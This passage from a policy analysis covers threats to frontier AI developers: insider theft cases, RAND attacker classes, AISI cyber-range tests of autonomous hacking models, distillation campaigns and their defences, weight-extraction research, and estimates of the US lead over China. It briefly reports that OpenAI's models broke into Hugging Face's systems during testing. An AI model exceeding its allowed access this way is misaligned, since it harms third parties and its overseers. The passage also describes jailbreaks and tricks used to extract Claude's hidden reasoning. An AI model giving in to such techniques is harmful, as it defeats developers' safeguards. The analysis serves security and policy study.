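The clearest case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, because it ended in a conviction. He joined the company in 2019 and worked on software for its supercomputing data centres. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The secrets concerned the infrastructure for training models rather than a finished model. In 2023 he also founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models.

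In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the theft as being for China's benefit. The judge later set aside the espionage counts because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Business Today, 2026), but the seven theft convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

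Google's investigators did not confront Ding until December 2023, about 19 months after he began copying files, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. They did so after an alert about some of his uploads. Prosecutors alleged that he had disguised the copying and that a colleague had scanned his access badge to make it look as if he was at work. He fits RAND's description of an OC3 insider, who has modest resources and very good access.

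The failure of the espionage counts also shows how hard it can be to identify the actor in a threat model. Google loses the same secrets whether a government ordered the theft or an engineer hoped to get rich. But section 225 directs the Governing Council to keep models from adversary countries, and a private theft can help a government that had no part in it.

The case against an OpenAI engineer is at a much earlier stage. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and permanent US resident, on 9 October 2026. On 30 September, OpenAI had found a hidden recording device attached to the back of a television in an executive conference room. Investigators later found a similar device in a bag with his wallet and identification, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The criminal complaint also alleges that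 he planned to place more devices and had asked about meeting rooms and calendars. He allegedly used an AI productivity agent for some of these inquiries, according to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*.

Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. They did not charge him with espionage or theft of trade secrets, and the complaint does not explain why he wanted the recordings. But the attorney general described the incident as an attempted theft of sensitive communications and spoke of a threat to national security. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. These are allegations, and he is presumed innocent.

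If the allegations are true, the method was one that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had added to RAND's list only ten weeks before. Frudd reported in The Epoch Times that the conference room often hosted confidential discussions of product plans, strategic decisions and dealings with the government. A microphone there could pick up those discussions without anyone breaking into the company's network. OpenAI found the device about two days after investigators think it was installed, and said that its own AI models helped trace it to the engineer. Detection was much quicker than at Google, but two cases are too few to suggest that developers have generally improved.

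Outsiders have broken into AI companies as well. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had gotten into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual and did not tell the FBI. The public learned of the breach more than a year after it happened.

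In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during testing its own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). RAND's five classes describe people or governments that want something and have a certain amount of money to get it, so they don't cover a model that breaks into another company while doing a task. Gekker and colleagues report that experts considered a related problem, AI systems attacking the infrastructure that hosts them, one of the ten most cost-effective to work on.

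### Why the lack of a known weight theft is weak evidence

The International AI Safety Report found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and the cases that became public in 2026 don't confirm one either. Ding's convictions concern infrastructure, and OpenAI has found no sign that Alfozan took weights.

This is only limited reassurance, because such thefts usually don't become public. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim doesn't notice anything missing. RAND noted that most long-running intrusions by sophisticated groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The frontier models most worth stealing are at most a few years old, so a theft could easily have happened without coming to light yet.

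The lack of a public case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights should only slightly lower an analyst's estimate that it has happened, because a theft by a competent intelligence service would probably stay secret. Suppose, for illustration, that the analyst starts with an estimate of 30% and thinks such a theft would have had a one in five chance of becoming public by now. By Bayes' rule, the lack of a public case lowers the estimate to (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7), or about 26%. With a four in five chance of exposure, it would fall to about 8%.

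The lack of public reports is weaker evidence about theft by states than about theft by others. Someone who steals a model to publish it reveals the theft, as happened with the Meta and Mistral models, and a criminal who wants to sell one has to tell potential buyers. A state can keep the weights to itself. Other researchers might recognise the model if the state put it into a public product, but a military or intelligence agency could use it internally without that risk.

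None of this is evidence that a theft has happened. Officials with access to classified reports might know, but their public statements add little. Frudd reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called both commercial and state-sponsored espionage a reality, and that the case he discussed was the OpenAI arrest. Companies also lack a good way to share information about threats and incidents. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked improving this as the second-highest priority in AI security. Otherwise, several developers could each see part of the same operation and none would recognise it.

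### Why methods may be easier to take than weights

Stealing a model's weights requires a large data transfer, so a developer can watch for one or limit how fast data leaves its network. Neither precaution would stop an employee from remembering a training method that takes only a few sentences to explain, or a listening device from recording someone describing it.

More people also need to know the methods than need to copy the weights. According to RAND, most work with a finished model doesn't require being able to read and copy all its weights, so a developer can let staff use the model through restricted software. But researchers can't improve a training method without knowing what it is, and the engineers who run it need much of the same information. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe, code, documents and people's memories are each open to different attacks, and an adversary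 may need only one of these sources.

A rival might learn something about a model's design from its published test results, answers, or response times, but some methods leave no obvious trace in the finished product. Internal AI tools can also leak information. For example, a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may reveal restricted work to an employee who doesn't have permission to see it.

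According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a method's value doesn't seem to depend on its size, so developers can't count on their most important secrets being too complicated to steal. Some secrets are that complicated, however. A complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and a thief who has heard only the general idea could spend months working out the details. Some methods also give an advantage for only a few weeks before competitors discover them independently or find something better. Stealing a method is therefore easier than stealing a set of weights, but stealing everything needed to build an equally good model may not be.

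Insiders are the main concern for this reason. Someone with Ding's access could take documents, and someone who attended the right meetings might learn the methods without needing any. The developer would also find it hard to tell whether a competitor had stolen an idea or developed it independently.

### How AI changes the attacker classes

RAND's scale assumes that more capable operations need more people, money and time. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, suggest that this is becoming less true for computer intrusions. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported success against a much harder target.

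Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, so the company is at least loosely comparable to an AI developer. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections and no planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research section without human help. They formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

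Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways:

- AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse.
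- The network had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was monitoring it or responding to the intrusion.
- AISI had switched off one set of Windows security features because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, though they still had no login credentials.

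The last condition makes the test less informative about an attack from the internet, but the test is still relevant to developers because an adversary could get a similar starting position through a compromised supplier or a device that an insider connected to the network. A dishonest employee would often start with more access, because employees have valid accounts. AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network in the next version.

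The lack of human defenders is a bigger reason for caution. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

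Other tests found clearer limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges involving real software and hardware. In the "Hard" group, the model's success rate was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the "Elite" group. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September, is less cautious. It states that, given the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

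The cost and time of the AISI runs fall within RAND's limits for OC1, the amateur class. An amateur may not be able to do the same yet, because the $168 covered only the computation in a prepared test. A real attacker would also need a model without effective safeguards, a way into the network, and some means of avoiding detection. If those become easy to get, people with OC1 or OC2 resources could carry out intrusions that used to need a skilled team. RAND's definitions would still work because they compare operations by capability, but its examples would be out of date, since a hobbyist with a strong enough model would no longer belong in OC1.

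Open-weight models could make this happen soon, since anyone can remove their safeguards. Haigh, citing AISI's reporting, put their lag behind the best closed models on cyber tasks at four to six months and expected open-weight models comparable to Astra in 2027. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025, but it cautioned that its more recent, narrower figure was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in ability. A thief who stole a frontier model's weights wouldn't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up and could use the stolen model to help with the next intrusion. This gives developers another reason to protect models that are good at hacking.

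Criminal groups in OC3 could use AI to attack many more targets at once. States gain less skill because their OC4 and OC5 operations already employ excellent hackers, but they could run more operations and save their best people for the hardest parts. They would also keep advantages a model can't provide, including legal protection for their operatives, access to communications networks, and spies inside companies. AI therefore narrows the gap between the classes mostly in remote intrusion and much less in human and physical operations.

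AI-assisted attacks are already happening outside tests. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that Britain's prime minister called a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions "AI-enabled" and that some services were still offline a week later. He could have meant anything from better phishing messages to a largely automated intrusion.

RAND collected its expert ratings for model weights before its 2024 report, and for algorithmic secrets at a workshop in May 2025. Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. If the department follows that advice, it could keep RAND's attacker classes and routes but would need new estimates of what attackers in the lower classes can do, starting with remote intrusion.

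## How can an adversary copy a model's abilities through ordinary access?

An adversary who can't break into a developer or recruit its staff can still open an account and train its own model on the answers it gets, a technique called distillation. American officials and companies accused Chinese developers of doing this on a very large scale throughout 2026, and in September the NSA and two other agencies issued a public warning.

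### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student's developer first chooses the tasks it wants the student to do better, such as fixing software or solving mathematics problems. It then sends the teacher many questions about those tasks, saves the answers, and throws out the bad ones. In mathematics and programming, software can do much of this filtering by checking the final answer or running the code. The developer then trains the student on the remaining answers.

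The training resembles pre-training, except that the student learns to predict the teacher's text. If the teacher answered question x with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …],

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing the question and the earlier tokens. The sum falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

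In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They could train other models on the same examples without querying o1 again.

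An adversary can also use the teacher model to grade the answers of the model it is training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions to a problem and the training rewards the better ones, so someone or something has to grade them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude, Anthropic's model, grade answers against a set of criteria.

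The most valuable outputs are reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before it answers. They give the student model those steps to imitate as well as the final answer. Developers therefore try to hide the traces, and much of the contest between developers and distillers has been over access to them.

None of this requires getting past a guard or a firewall, so a developer could pass every test of its defences against intruders while a competitor collected millions of answers from its model.

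### What transfers and what doesn't

Distillation works well for skills that a developer can demonstrate in many examples. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Because both models were DeepSeek's, the experiment shows how well distillation can work but not how much the company copied from other developers.

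Distillation may improve a model's abilities in subjects beyond those in the examples. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes internal research in which distilled models became more helpful with dangerous biology or hacking even when the examples contained little about either. Anthropic gave no figures and has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but the finding is plausible because better general reasoning helps with most subjects. If it is right, a developer can't protect dangerous abilities just by blocking questions about them.

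Few of the teacher's safeguards carry over to the student. The teacher's screening programs aren't copied, just as they wouldn't be in a theft, and the student's developer can delete any refusals from the training examples. Anthropic accuses Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, of distilling American models' hacking skills before it released GLM-5.3. CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks so far, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

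Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it doesn't remove the need for advanced chips, as The Straits Times notes. The teacher's answers don't contain its architecture, training code or most of the other algorithmic secrets behind it. The student also learns only from those answers, so a company that relied on distillation alone would have trouble surpassing the model it copies.

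### Recovering the weights through the interface

Another kind of attack uses carefully chosen queries to calculate a model's parameters. A fully successful attack would give the attacker a copy of the model, but no published attack has come close to this for a large model.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, gives the best-known result, a way to recover most of the information in a model's last layer from its outputs. That layer multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have tens of thousands of tokens, but every list of scores comes from only h numbers, so all the lists lie in a space of h dimensions. An attacker who collects more than h lists can use standard linear algebra to find h, and then the matrix itself, up to an unknown linear transformation.

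The researchers recovered this layer from two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They estimated that recovering it from the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The attack relied on API features that revealed information about the scores, and OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. The attack recovered nothing from the many layers below the last one.

Attackers have done better with tiny networks. In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used about three million queries to recover a 100,000-parameter network for recognising handwritten digits almost exactly. Frontier models are millions of times larger, and their services reveal much less about each calculation, so for now an adversary who wants the weights has to steal them.

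### The American accusations

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of deliberate campaigns to distil American models. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, he wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and used jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) to expose proprietary information. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he also argued that abilities acquired this way might not last as detection improved. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plans would worry Chinese developers much.

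On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defence, published an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies stated that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

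According to the advisory, the companies reached the models through the developers' APIs, cloud providers, and aggregators, which offer many developers' models in one place and can strip out information about the user. They also used "transfer stations", grey-market services that resell access and hide where a request comes from. Some bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among their engineers. If a developer blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another. The companies also tested the answers for signs of tampering.

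The agencies judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by Beijing. The Straits Times reports that Chinese policy documents promote distillation for industry but contain no instruction to distil American models.

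The advisory recommended that American developers take three steps:

- detect suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use
- subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers
- share intelligence with other developers, cloud platforms and aggregators

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 first came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot also includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download. These problems make the lists a poor guide to which model contributed to which, but they don't undermine the main accusation, which the developers' own records support.

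### What the developers have reported

OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was using new, disguised methods to get around its defences, according to a memo described in the Taipei Times (2026). Later that month, Anthropic reported that it had linked more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

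The numbers in Anthropic's September report were much higher. The daily averages below are totals divided by the number of days, and those for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that the count covers all of May, June and July.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
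| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Part of the increase since February may come from better detection. Also, not every exchange yields a new training example. Zhipu, for instance, used many of its exchanges to tidy up reasoning it had already collected.

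Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot presented Claude's replies as coming from its Kimi model and saved at least some of them for training. Over ten days, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. In one request, a user whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military asked for analysis of surveillance footage of a particular person. Forwarding the requests sent customers' data to an American company, apparently without their knowledge.

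Distillers don't need accounts of their own. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, and Anthropic believes it did so to harvest customers' conversations.

### What the Chinese companies' defenders say

Distillation is a normal technique. Helen Toner told a Senate committee in April that leading developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, such as Google's Gemini Flash series. She added that academics often distil commercial models in their research, which Toner (2026) calls largely legitimate. American companies have also distilled each other's models. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale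 campaigns*.

Distillation is also not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models through contract terms. The developers have a stronger complaint about how distillers got access. Anthropic reports that proxy services used stolen credit cards and API keys, which would be wrong whatever the buyer did with the answers. The developers' position on the use of their outputs is more awkward because, as CyberScoop points out, writers, artists and news organisations are suing them over the material they trained on.

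In July, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations unjustified and a double standard, and noted that some American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to the Romanian report *China respinge posibilele sancțiuni americane împotriva companiilor de IA* in Curierul Național. In talks in Chengdu the same month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to The Straits Times. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

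### How much of China's progress does it explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimated in Hindustan Times that without distillation, a gap of about three to six months could almost double, which would still leave Chinese developers less than a year behind the leaders.

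The disagreement is sharpest over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in mid-July. Kratsios said Moonshot built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, replied that Fable had been public only since 1 July and that nobody could generate the data, train a model and release it in two weeks. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI added that a model this good requires reinforcement learning with a lot of computing power. Both comments appear in Dir.bg's *Разследване*, a Bulgarian article based on TechCrunch's reporting.

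Hancock's dates are slightly too favourable to Moonshot, because customers were already using Fable 5 by 11 June, when WinBuzzer (2026) reported on its safeguards. His argument still makes it unlikely that Fable was the main source of K3's abilities, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution late in training, since the Shanghai researchers used only about 5,000 answers. Moonshot had also been collecting answers from older Claude models for months.

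Better evidence could narrow the disagreement:

- **Account records** can show who collected what. Anthropic matched internet addresses and request data to companies, and in some cases to particular researchers. But records of collection don't reveal how much the answers improved the final model.
- **Similarities between models** are suggestive. Some Chinese models call themselves Claude or ChatGPT, but they could have picked this up from the many chatbot conversations on the public internet. A hidden statistical pattern that a developer had planted in its answers would be much more convincing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that officials found American "watermarks" in Chinese models, but the Treasury hasn't explained what they are.
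- **Technical innovations** point the other way. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, a more efficient network design. DeepSeek couldn't have learned to build this from Claude's answers.
- **Training records** would be best. A developer could train the same model with and without the distilled examples and measure the difference. Only the Chinese companies could run this test on their own models, and they have little reason to publish the result.

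Natural experiments may help in the meantime. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil other developers' models, and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. His reported reason was that distillation lets a company approach the frontier but makes it hard to pass, although The Information reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. Anthropic's new defences in October provide another test. If distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress, that progress should slow as the supply of data shrinks. The results would take time to interpret, because distillers have stockpiled answers and can move to other American models.

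### Defences and what they cost honest users

Anthropic estimated in October that new measures had cut the data distillers harvested from Claude by 90 to 99% (Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026)), though the company can only count the distillation it recognises. The remaining data could also still be useful. The same percentage cut to the roughly 190 million exchanges in the September report would have left between 1.9 million and 19 million, more than the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment.

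**Identity checks** make fraudulent accounts more expensive. Anthropic can require suspicious users to verify their identity and bans those who fail. Honest users lose some privacy and face delays, and a few may lack acceptable documents. A distiller using a verified customer's stolen API key can avoid the check, because the requests appear to come from that customer.

**Detecting coordinated accounts** works better than judging requests one at a time, because each request can look harmless. The agencies advised developers to look for accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Proxy services try to avoid detection by mixing this activity with other customers' traffic, and one ran more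 than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba switched to a second pool.

A business that runs AI agents overnight can look much like a distiller. Anthropic says its new detection system has a false alarm rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate applies to individual requests, a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day could still wrongly block up to 100,000 of them. Anthropic also charges for blocked requests to make failed distillation attempts expensive, so some legitimate customers may pay for answers they never get.

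**Hiding reasoning** protects the most useful training data, but users lose a way to check how the model reached its answer. It is also hard to do well. Claude used to return a coded reference to its reasoning, which the API could look up later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning text. Another distiller tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, then used the successful ones at scale. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the part of a conversation that comes before the reasoning, which also affects programmers with ordinary reasons to edit it.

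**Altering answers** can spoil a distiller's data without revealing that the developer has noticed. The agencies suggested giving shallower reasoning, switching suspected distillers to a weaker model, or adding controlled noise, which also makes answers less accurate. An honest user flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies wanted developers to warn safety researchers and outside evaluators, since secretly altered answers would make their test results misleading.

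Anthropic had already faced this objection. At its launch in June, Fable 5 silently limited some help with AI development, and researchers protested. Accounts differ on whether it also secretly degraded answers to suspected distillers. WinBuzzer reports that the design allowed this, while *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* states that those users were told when the service switched them to an older model. Anthropic soon made the hidden limits visible, but three months later the government recommended hidden changes for suspected distillers.

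**Sharing intelligence** is the only way to see a campaign that spreads its requests across several companies. Developers can exchange internet addresses, timing patterns and the names of suspicious resellers. But this could pass information about customers to other companies or the government, and one developer's mistake could get a customer blocked everywhere.

The defences might also cost Anthropic about 5 to 7% of its revenue, Hindustan Times reports. A competitor that doesn't adopt similar defences can undo much of the benefit. Zhipu gave up on extracting hacking skills from Fable because of its safeguards, then moved to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model, which its staff thought had weaker protection.

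The most reliable defence is not to offer a model to the public. Anthropic found no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations can use. But withholding a model also denies it to honest users, and gives an adversary who wants its abilities more reason to steal the weights.

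## Which models would matter most in an adversary's hands?

A foreign government gains little by stealing a model if it can download one just as good. Section 225 leaves the CDAO Governing Council to work out which models would endanger national security, and a ranking by ability alone would include some that no adversary needs to steal. A better measure is how much a theft would add to what the adversary can already do. The council could estimate this by asking four questions about each model:

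- What harm could an adversary do with it, or what advantage would it gain?
- Does the adversary already have an equivalent?
- If not, how long would it take to get one without stealing anything?
- Does it have the computing power to use what it takes?

For work that many copies of a model can share, the answers fit into a rough formula:

gain from theft = (monthly value of the work with the stolen model − monthly value without it) × months until the adversary would have an equivalent anyway

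Computing power affects both monthly values because it limits how many copies the adversary can run.

### An invented example

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants to run AI hacking agents and has enough work for 100 copies of a model. Model A is closed and nine months ahead of any rival. Model B is also closed, but the service already uses an equally capable open-weight model. Each copy of A does work worth 10 points a month, while each copy of B or the open-weight model does work worth 4. A copy of A needs 64 chips and a copy of the open-weight model needs 32. B's developer has found a way to run each copy of B on eight chips, which nobody else will match for three months.

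| | Service has 6,400 chips | Service has 640 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly work with the open-weight model | 400 points (100 copies) | 80 points (20 copies) |
| Monthly work with A | 1,000 points (100 copies) | 100 points (10 copies) |
| Monthly work with B | 400 points (100 copies) | 320 points (80 copies) |
| Total gain from stealing A | 5,400 points over nine months | 180 points over nine months |
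| Total gain from stealing B | None | 720 points over three months |

If the service has plenty of chips, only A is worth stealing, but if it has a tenth as many, B is worth four times as much as A, even though B can't do anything the service couldn't already do. The service might not need B's weights if it could steal the method that lets B run with less computing power.

The formula doesn't work when A can do something that no other model can. If A could find a weakness in an encryption system, an adversary might need only ten copies, so a shortage of chips would offer little protection. The formula also counts every month equally, but an attack on a power grid could do all its damage in the first week. The council would therefore have to decide what an adversary is likely to use a model for before counting the adversary's chips.

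China is short of advanced chips but still has a substantial number. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that chips and memory limit Chinese developers, and that the country's abundant electricity can't make up for the shortage. Ahmed (2026) also cites export controls among the developers' problems in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But the United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. China could certainly run a stolen model, though probably for fewer users than the model's owner could. North Korea would be closer to the right-hand column of the table.

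### What counts as an equivalent

Stealing a model can be worth a lot even to an adversary that can already use it through an account. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the group was using its service, but it could not have seen the same campaign if the group had been running stolen weights on its own servers.

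Attackers can also do serious harm with freely available models. In a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, so securing an equally capable American model would not have protected the banks.

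Whether two models are equivalent depends on the task. In August Z.ai announced that its GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming security flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78%. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that in a separate six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. An intelligence service would therefore still gain a good deal by stealing Mythos 5, even though a programmer who wants to find and fix bugs could use either model.

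These tests also cover only models that developers have disclosed. A Chinese laboratory or military unit may have a better model that it hasn't announced, and finding out is a job for the intelligence agencies.

### How large is the American lead?

CAISI has published the most detailed estimates of how long Chinese developers take to catch up. It borrows a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. The probability that model i solves task j is

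p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. CAISI fits these numbers to the results of many models, giving equal weight to cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then looks for the American model whose ability matches the Chinese one's and counts the months between their releases.

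CAISI (2026) used this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI's result is more convincing because CAISI committed to its tests beforehand and included some that developers could not have trained on.

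The gap between the models varies widely by subject. V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics competition, against 100% for GPT-5.5. On a set of hard hacking challenges, it scored about 32%, against 71% for GPT-5.5. If the council were worried about hacking, the overall figure of eight months would be of little use.

Other estimates compare different things. AISI looked only at open-weight models' cyber skills. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, gave a Senate hearing a figure for the overall US lead over China, The Cipher Brief reported. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with the company's own Mythos Preview. Bloomberg Intelligence used scores on LiveBench, a public set of questions and puzzles, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after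 DeepSeek gains* (2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an earlier Z.ai model, gives separate results for overall ability and cyber skills.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Comparison | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| 19 May | Emil Michael, in The Cipher Brief | China in general | 6 to 12 months |
| 8 July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
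| 8 July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| 29 September | Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3, building cyberattacks | About 5 months |
| 5 October | Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, LiveBench | 3% of the score |
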